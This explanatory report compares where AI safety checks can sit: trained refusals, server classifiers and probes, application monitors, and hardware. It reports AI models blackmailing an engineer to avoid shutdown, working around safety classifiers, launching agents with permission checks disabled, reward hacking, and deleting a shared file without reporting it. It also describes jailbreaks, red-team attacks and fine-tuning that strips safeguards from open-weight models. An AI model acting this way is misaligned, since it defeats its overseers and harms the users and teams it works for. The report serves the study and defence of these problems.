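# Where AI safety checks should live: model weights, servers, applications or hardware

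## What are the layers between a model and its user, and what makes a check hold?

A safety check on an AI system is any mechanism that limits or records what the system does. Examples include a chatbot's trained refusal to help with a weapon, a filter that cuts off an answer halfway, and a dialogue box that asks the user to approve a payment. Developers can train a check into the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, or run it on the servers through which people reach the model. Makers of applications and operating systems can build checks into the user's software. There are also proposals to enforce certain checks through chips and their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device's hardware.

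These four places differ in what information reaches them and who can change them. Much depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. People reach a hosted model only through servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them and alter them.

### One request through a hosted chatbot

Suppose someone asks a chat app why a laboratory experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. A doctoral student and a person planning an attack might both ask this in the same words.

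The user's question starts in the client, the application on the user's side, such as a phone app, browser or coding tool. The client has more usable information about the user's situation than any other layer, such as the account, the document open on the screen and the task so far. Some clients include agent software, which lets a model use tools, and these clients also have a record of which files and services the model can access. The operating system controls whether the client can read a folder or open a network connection, and it applies the same rules whatever the conversation is about.

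The text then goes to the provider's serving layer, the software that passes requests to the model and returns its answers. This layer ties the request to an account and usually adds a system message, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's words. It also runs classifiers, models that label a request or answer, for example as harmful or harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier system. A fast classifier checks only whether the conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI's examples of restricted help include troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment. Vetted life-science organisations can get looser settings, so the student's answer may depend on a record of who is asking, which can't be inferred from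 the question.

The text then goes to the model, which turns it into numbers, runs them through the weights and produces an answer one fragment at a time. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited biological requests, so the model may decline without help from the filters. Two of the three models in the family also have classifiers that read the model's internal numbers while it writes. If the pattern suggests harmful text is coming, the system pauses sending text to the user until a separate check decides whether to resume.

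All of this arithmetic runs on chips, which multiply numbers and move data between memories and between machines. An answer about a virus culture and a sonnet of the same length take nearly the same operations on different numbers. Those numbers encode the words, but recovering their meaning would take another model running alongside the first, which would itself be a filter. Hardware is better suited to showing how much computing is happening and where. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that hardware mechanisms offer unique ways to monitor which computations run and who runs them. It adds that these mechanisms cannot monitor for every kind of threat and that some need specialised hardware.

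Some checks run after the user has received the answer. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across conversations that no single message would show, and the company can restrict or ban an account based on those patterns. The model's weights don't store a user's earlier conversations.

The serving layer alone can determine what a person gets. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split for the next version. The instructions given to a model also matter. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, the safety instructions in the site's system message improved how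 the model handled harmful requests.

### The same request on a downloaded model

Now the same person downloads an open-weight model and asks the same question on a computer at home. Without an account, nothing ties the question to a history or to a list of vetted laboratories. No filter checks the text unless the user installs one. The user writes the system message, picks the client and decides whether to keep logs. The model may still refuse, because its training to refuse is stored in the weights. But the user now has the weights on disk, and Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

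| Layer | What it sees | Who runs it for a hosted model | Who runs it for a downloaded model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application and agent software | The user's situation, files, tools and actions | The app's maker, often the provider | The user |
| Operating system | Files, permissions, network connections | The user or an employer | The user or an employer |
| Serving layer | Text of requests and answers, account history | The provider | The user, if anyone |
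| Weights | Text of the current conversation | The provider | The user, who can alter them |
| Firmware and chip | Arithmetic and data movement | The provider or a cloud company, on a manufacturer's design | The user or a cloud company, on a manufacturer's design |

Stamos (2026), in the Stanford lecture *AI Safety Part I*, says that closed models have trained refusals plus filters, monitoring, rate limits and usage policies, while open-weight models have only the trained refusals. That is true for someone who runs the model at home, but not for open-weight models in general. A company can serve one from its own machines behind its own filters, and its customers are then in the same position as users of any hosted model. Control depends on who has the weights and the machine they run on.

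The bottom row of the table explains much of the interest in chips. When a user runs a downloaded model, hardware is the only layer over which someone else, the manufacturer, might keep some control. But hardware also provides the least information about what the user is doing.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has two old ideas about where a check belongs. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main threat was a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write programs to get at other people's data. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user is allowed to do.

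Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof. The system must invoke it every time; any programs that can skip it become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the other requirements. It must also be small enough that its analysis and testing can be shown to be complete, since otherwise there is no basis for certifying anything.

A commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, failed on all of them, and several teams had already broken into it. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. Counting the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because with its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

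The Next Web's opinion piece *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* argues that a modern language model can't be its own reference monitor because it fails all three requirements. A document that the model reads can override its instructions, tools can make it act on someone else's behalf, and nobody can audit billions of parameters the way they audit a small program. This seems correct about enforcement, but it leaves open how useful a trained refusal is as one barrier among several. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats AI agents as a kind of operating system, makes a similar case against rules written into the prompt. The rule and the untrusted text arrive in the same input, so the text can override even a carefully worded rule.

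Moving the check outside the model is therefore necessary, but *Ring-0 by Default* gives two reasons why it isn't enough. The check must cover every path, and if the monitor is itself a model, it still reads text that the agent controls. The second reason also applies to the filters on hosted chatbots. A provider can route every request through these filters and users can't edit them, so they come close to meeting two of Anderson's requirements, but they are far too large to verify. On a deliberately hard test set, OpenAI found that its two-tier system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Those rates may be useful, but a reference monitor in Anderson's sense must work in every case, and it must be possible to show that it does.

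Anderson also listed the concept's assumptions: reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machine, protected communications and hardware that works properly. A person running a downloaded model at home owns the machine, so the assumption of physical protection fails.

### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) discussed where to place functions in a computer network. They argued that some functions can be done completely and correctly only with knowledge that the application at the end points of a communication has. A lower layer can supply a partial version, which may improve performance, but the application still has to carry out the complete function.

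Their main example is moving a file from computer A to computer B. The disk may return bad data, the software may garble the file while copying it, a processor may make a passing error, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer may crash midway. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these five dangers. So the transfer program should store a checksum (a short number calculated from the file's contents) with the file, read the finished copy back from B's disk, recalculate the checksum and compare it with the stored one. If the two differ, the program tries again. With this check in place, a more reliable network only reduces how often the program has to retry.

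A network at MIT verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that files arrived intact. But one gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data inside its own memory, where no checksum applied. The fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare files by hand with old printed listings.

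Similarly, with the virus question, a filter can establish that the text concerns a virus. But whether the answer does harm depends on who asked, what equipment they have and what they do next, and the provider never receives most of that information.

### Why the two ideas pull apart

Anderson's requirements favour a small mechanism, usually low in the system, that nothing can get around. The end-to-end argument favours putting functions closer to the application, which has the relevant knowledge. These two principles conflicted little for Air Force files, because someone with authority could write down in advance who may read what, and the monitor only had to look it up. Nobody can write such a list for the meanings of sentences. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for authorising high-risk actions by AI systems, says that the reference monitor concept specifies where enforcement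 must sit and what properties it needs, but not which intent, approval or evidence should govern an action.

*Kairos* (2026) runs into the same problem with a monitor at the boundary between an agent and the rest of the computer. The monitor sees every event in both directions, but whether an action is authorised often depends on where an instruction originally came from and what the user intended. The monitor can only approximate the instruction's origin, and it cannot specify the user's intent in advance. If it can only allow or block actions, it will therefore either block legitimate work or let attacks through. *Kairos* reduces this problem by holding changes in a staging area until the monitor has validated them. This helps with file edits, but less with messages to outsiders, which can't be recalled once sent.

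In the file transfer, the people at both ends want the file to arrive intact, but a person with a downloaded model and bad intentions is also an end point, the one with the most knowledge and the least reason to run a check. Saltzer and colleagues allowed for this problem. They thought applications should encrypt their own data, since only applications could manage the keys and confirm who sent what. But they also saw a use for automatic encryption across the whole network, in case a misbehaving user or program tried to send out something that should stay inside, and neither mechanism could replace the other. They called their argument a guideline and warned that identifying the right end points takes care.

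### Whom a check is meant to stop

The right place for a check depends on who is working against it. The three main possibilities are a user who wants the model's help to cause harm, a model that takes an action nobody asked for, and a developer or state that evades limits others expect it to observe, for instance by training a model in secret. Bengio and colleagues instead sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Systemic risks mostly fall outside this report's comparison because there is no particular request or computation to stop.

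The provider's servers are a natural place for checks against misuse, as long as the model stays on them. When the model itself misbehaves, the user normally wants the check to work, so a check on the user's own computer can be sensible, even for an open-weight model. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, and very rare cases in which it launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. These made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was apparently trying to finish the user's task. A developer or state that wants to evade a rule can switch off filters on its own servers, so those filters offer very little protection. Proposals for this case use hardware and remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware identifying the code it is running.

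### Five yardsticks

The first question to ask about a check is what it sees, which the table above outlines. The second is who can remove it, and how hard that would be. Anderson used the term "tamper-proof", but for weights and chips the realistic aim is usually tamper resistance, which means making alteration difficult.

How quickly a check can be corrected depends on where it runs. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5 had returned with a new classifier that blocked one jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, in over 99% of cases. That jailbreak had prompted US export controls. Corrections can also loosen a check. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Both changes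 took effect without users replacing anything. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot recall old copies or make anyone adopt the new one. New firmware can repair some faults in chips, but others remain until someone replaces the hardware.

Who can audit a check is a separate question from whether it works. Anyone can inspect open weights, but outsiders can examine a hosted filter only as far as the provider lets them. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute the exact wording of its policies and the reasoning of its safety monitor. In every round of testing, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which work across many prohibited requests. If it had found none, the system's security would still have been unknown, as Anderson concluded about failed attempts by the break-in teams of 1972.

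The last criterion is control, meaning who decides what the check forbids and for whom. A user who strips the refusals out of a downloaded model removes a check but never decided what it forbade. On a hosted model, the provider decides this, including which laboratories may ask about a failing virus experiment.

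## How far can a check trained into the weights be relied on?

A trained refusal goes wherever the weights go, including to a home computer. How well it works there depends on whether the training carries over to new situations and whether anyone has retrained the model since.

### How refusals get into a model

Developers train a chatbot in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, which gives it most of its knowledge. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it might follow a dangerous question with an answer, a forum argument or more questions. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, including sample conversations in which an assistant helps with most requests and declines others. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model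 writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Fine-tuning trains a model to refuse by shifting a very large number of weights slightly, and nobody writes a rule into the model at any stage. After a request similar to the harmful ones in the training data, the opening words of a refusal become more probable than the opening words of an answer. A request that looks different may not have the same effect. Developers can't list every situation in advance, so they rely on the tendency to refuse carrying over to new ones, and have to test the model to find out how far it does.

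*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates a case in which safety training had not generalised. Earlier tests had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, took drastic actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team considered three explanations. Claude's helpfulness and harmlessness training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have been a side effect of some other part of training, or the safety training might have had a gap. They largely favoured the third explanation, because almost all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, while the test gave the model tools and a goal. They think the model falls back on patterns from pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation, and those patterns include science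 fiction about AIs that behave badly. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

The team then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.)

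| What the extra training data showed | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| The assistant resists a temptation | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The assistant resists and explains its reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

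Training on scenarios very similar to the test, using only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, helped surprisingly little. Transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its values worked far better. In the advice data, a user rather than the assistant faces a temptation and asks the assistant what to do. Yet training on this data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text.

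How the team prepared the advice data also mattered a lot. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training. So if a developer announces that it has trained a model to behave in some way, outsiders learn very little about how well the training worked.

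Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. Because of the training, a low score on the test was also no longer good evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

Earlier training can change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that used synthetic documents about how the model should behave. Two models given the same fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on those documents.

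In December, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful account of Anthropic's experience in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, since Kutasov and colleagues showed only that some training data generalises well. Lindsey also mentioned incidents outside the laboratory in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Such behaviour may become harder to find because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves testers less to read.

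### How often trained conduct fails

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, a failure researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

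OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, with the other models in between. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so rates can differ widely even between models from one company. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), but the two worst models were closed. InternetUA also mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

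Twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of what agents do at work, so 0.8% isn't a forecast for any particular office. File permissions that forbade the deletion would have stopped it in every run, whichever model the agent used, while training only changed how likely it was.

Models trained to refuse harmful requests also sometimes fail to do so. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. Both are hosted models, so the figures may reflect filters as well as training. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance would grow to about 77% over 50 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider may ban the account long before the fiftieth, although it can't ban someone who runs a model at home.

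### What the model can't know

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that people could easily misuse a model even if training made it refuse every request it could recognise as harmful, because the model lacks the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. The text of a phishing email is ordinary. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. Biology raises the same difficulty because most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is about general laboratory work. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan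 and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious links already catch phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also think it is easier to identify a malicious account afterwards than to judge each request as it arrives, because an analyst may then have hundreds of requests to examine, and sometimes an actual attack as evidence of intent.

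Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that models should refuse to produce it. They also say that aligning models isn't useless.

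Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but corrected their essay after a reader objected. The reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented, so it can only refuse all intimate images or allow them all. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but added that many developers accept this trade-off because refusing all nudes is a much smaller loss than refusing all emails. The model lacks the information it needs in both cases, so the loss from refusing the whole category seems a better test of whether a trained refusal is worthwhile than whether safety is a "model property".

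The failing virus experiment is a hard case by that test. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could say that information about creating pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard parts for an attacker were practical ones, like growing cells without killing them. OpenAI now restricts that kind of troubleshooting. More capable models have therefore made it more harmful to answer the wrong person, but the question still looks the same whether an attacker or a doctoral student asks it.

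The argument is weaker for an agent's own conduct. Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge this, saying the argument applies less strongly to accidents and some other failures. An agent about to delete a shared file can often look up who uses it, or ask. Better training can help in such cases because the model can get the information it needs.

### What changes when the weights are public

Further fine-tuning can remove a refusal that was trained into a model's weights. Pretraining gave the model its knowledge of chemistry or computer security, and fine-tuning then made certain answers less likely but left most of that knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them again to make those answers more likely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough. *Open Technical Problems in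 Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) states that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers can therefore only hope to make removing them burdensome.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. A company might train an open-weight model on its own harmless documents and find that it refuses less than before. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that standard evaluations often miss such changes.

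Removing a trained-in check is harder for the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. But once one such group removes the check and shares the altered copy, everyone else can download it without knowing anything about fine-tuning.

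The developer also can't recall a model once its weights are released. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Removing the official download would only have made the model harder to find. Licences also do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence prohibited it.

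Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before an open release than before a hosted one, because they have so little control over a model once it is openly released. This conclusion carries some weight because Z.AI, which develops open-weight models, co-wrote the framework. The framework covers misuse and accidents but not the danger of humans losing control of an AI system, because the team found no substantial evidence that open release makes that danger worse.

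### How many altered models there are

Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. For scale, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing text-generating models, had more than 200,000 of them in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Researchers have also found versions of open-weight models trained for malicious tasks.

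The clearest evidence of serious harm concerns images. Altered versions of open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this content harmful in any context, so a refusal would be right every time and would require no further information. But users of these tools have the weights and can remove the refusal.

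For text models, a count of altered versions doesn't show how many people use them or what for. Some users probably just want a model that declines fewer ordinary questions. Nobody has central logs of what happens on private computers, so anyone estimating misuse has to rely on what people publish or on known incidents.

### Hosted models that allow fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 study in which fine-tuning removed safeguards from both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is hosted this way, and the open-weight Llama-2. The paper argues that restricting open-weight models therefore misses the more fundamental weakness, which exists wherever customers can fine-tune.

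Hosted models share this weakness, but their providers can do more about it. A provider can inspect the training data, test the altered model before anyone uses it and keep its filters running. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TAMPERBENCH* that attackers can craft training data to get past a provider's screening. Even then, a provider that finds an altered model being misused can switch it off.

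Researchers have designed some defences that run during fine-tuning and others that repair a model afterwards. Both kinds need somebody with control over the process to apply them. The developer loses that control once a model is downloaded, so it has to build any defence into the weights before release.

### Training against tampering

Dozens of such defences exist. An early example is TAR (Tamirisa et al., 2024). Unlike normal safety training, which rewards a model for refusing now, TAR aims for a model that will still refuse after an attack. The training software repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, measures how much of the safeguard is left, and adjusts the original weights so that more of it would survive the next attack.

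Unlearning targets a model's knowledge rather than its refusals. The developer trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. Casper and colleagues caution that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has learned it. A model can stop giving certain answers while its weights still contain most of what it needs to produce them. Fine-tuning may then restore those answers much faster than it could teach them from scratch.

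Researchers often measure a defence's resistance in steps, each a single round of adjustments to the weights. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Outside teams that attack the same kind of defence have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. This gap suggests that the attacks in the original papers were too weak. Each group also chose its own attacks and measures of harm, so the defences were hard to compare.

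*TamperBench* was an attempt to fix this with a single set of tests. Hossain and colleagues subjected each of 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. Some used harmless data to imitate accidents, and others were deliberate attacks on the weights or on the model's internal numbers while it ran. For each model-attack pair, the team tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result. An automated grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

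They also counted a result only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10% from where it started. Without this limit, the search turned up models that appeared very harmful because they complied with every request, but that had lost much of their ability to give useful help.

All 21 models failed, with the worst attack within the cap producing an average harmfulness score above 0.74 for each. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with special defences. TAR's developers had released one of these themselves, so a faulty reconstruction of the defence can't explain its failure. Ordinary fine-tuning into an assistant had no consistent effect on resistance, as it seemed to help in one family of models and hurt in another.

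The benchmark has limits. All 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), though the team also tested models with 32 and 70 billion. The harmfulness score rates the models' written answers, not the harm those answers would cause in the world. The result also assumes an attacker willing to try many configurations, although doing so takes only modest resources for a small model. The defences still fall short despite these limits, because they were supposed to stop that kind of attacker.

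Defences against tampering may have the same weakness as Anthropic's test-like training. A developer trains the model against the attacks it can simulate, and the model does well against those, but an attacker then uses a different one. One advantage of openness is that Hossain and colleagues needed no developer's permission to find this out.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*TamperBench* measured whether models still refused. Rather than rely on refusals, developers can filter the pretraining data, removing documents on a dangerous subject before training begins. A model that has never learned the subject doesn't need to refuse questions about it, and fine-tuning can't bring back knowledge the model never had.

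In a 2025 project called Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, a size given in *The Open-Weight Problem*, a blog post about the research. The resulting models scored close to random guessing on tests of knowledge about these threats but kept their general abilities. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

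The team then tried to teach a filtered model the missing subject. According to the University of Oxford, the model withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on more than 300 million tokens, drawn from as many as 25,000 papers on topics such as virology. Oxford describes this as over ten times better than earlier methods. For other kinds of defence, outsiders have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps, but the 10,000-step figure comes from the method's developers, and the history of such figures is a reason for caution. A determined group could continue past 300 million tokens, but it would have to collect the material and teach the model a subject, which is much more work than changing the model's behaviour.

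A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if someone supplies it, for example by pasting documents into the prompt or connecting a search tool. Its general reasoning ability still applies to any text it receives. Anyone who downloads the model can do either. Filtering therefore works best against people who don't know which documents to look for.

Filtering training data also suits some dangers better than others. Casper and colleagues, surveying the evidence, find that removing a whole scientific or engineering domain can make safeguards more durable, but removing very narrow scientific topics or examples of simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, does not. It is unclear how well filtering suits computer security, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Removing what a model knows about finding software flaws would also make it less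 useful to the people who repair them.

Filtering training data raises another form of Narayanan and Kapoor's problem. The filter is applied before the model has any users, so it treats them all alike, including the vaccine researcher. Whether that is acceptable again depends on what users would lose without the whole category. It may be reasonable to leave virology out of a general model that anyone can download, if laboratories can get help elsewhere.

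### The case of gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and others found data filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. This result is hard to interpret, because the cause could be how the developers filtered or how much they removed. Developers often do not publish how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it, which makes the result difficult to compare with Deep Ignorance.

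The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more reassuring result. OpenAI fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss adversarially, as an attacker would, and reported that they did not reach the company's thresholds for high capability. Both results can be true. If filtering added little, the reassurance came mostly from the model not being capable enough to be very dangerous, even without its safeguards. That is a good reason to release a particular model, but it has to be established again for each new one and will stop holding as open-weight models improve. The report also warns that safeguards remain difficult to evaluate reliably, so their effect against real attackers is uncertain.

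Larger models can learn more from fewer examples, so a few harmful documents that the filter misses may matter more, and developers may have to filter more thoroughly. Models can also infer facts that no single document contains by combining pieces from many harmless ones. Casper and colleagues regard both as open problems. If a filter fails, the developer may discover it only at the end of a long and expensive training run, and might then have to start again.

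Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a 2026 method that might let developers make knowledge of a subject available to some users but not others. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* confines dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications, to specific modules within a model that developers can switch on or off. A provider could in principle turn on a virology module for a vetted laboratory and keep it off for the public. For an open release, the developer would have to leave the module out of the download, because anyone who had it could switch it on.

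## What do filters and monitoring on the provider's servers add?

A provider that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can add checks that users can't edit. These checks can stop an answer even when the model fails to refuse as it was trained to. The need for extra safeguards grew in 2025, when several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues report.

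### The parts of the serving layer

A request usually passes through an input classifier before it reaches the model. This classifier can block an openly harmful question using little computation, but it has to classify the question without access to the model's answer.

An output classifier reads the chatbot's answer. Chatbots send text to the user as they generate it, so the classifier rescores the unfinished answer after each token and stops the stream if the score passes a threshold. It can't take back text the user has already received.

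A probe works on the model's activations, the internal numbers the model produces while processing text. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

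Each of these checks covers one conversation at a time. To find misuse spread over many sessions or accounts, the provider has to store logs and search them for patterns. It can also verify its users' identities, which makes a ban harder to evade and allows looser filters for people it has vetted.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built its input and output classifiers from written rules. The team called these rules a constitution, but they are separate from the document about Claude's character. They list permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as scaling up production of restricted chemicals. A model without harmlessness training wrote example requests and answers of both kinds. Software then translated and paraphrased the examples and added known jailbreaks, and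 the team trained the classifiers on the results. A developer can change what the filter blocks by editing the rules and repeating the process.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By Anthropic's estimate, the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

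The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks instead of people. That version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It refused an additional 0.38% of live requests and raised computing costs by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours apply to the prototype and the 0.38% to the later version, so together they are not evidence that one filter was both that robust and that unobtrusive.

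### The second version

Further attacks exposed a weakness in judging requests and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent material, or get the model to answer in language that looked harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but needed 50% more compute.

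They then put a check that uses less compute in front of it. This first check can be oversensitive because a flag leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. In the final version, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's slightly more. The combination outperformed either part alone, apparently because the two make somewhat different mistakes.

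The probe has to score every token, but each training example had only one label for the whole exchange. If a conversation began with a page of ordinary chemistry and turned harmful only at the end, a simple training method would teach the probe to score the ordinary page as harmful too. The team instead gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not block an answer.

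Human attackers tested each stage of the design. This time there were eight target questions, and the team counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of them answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Added computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Live requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
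| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No technique got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

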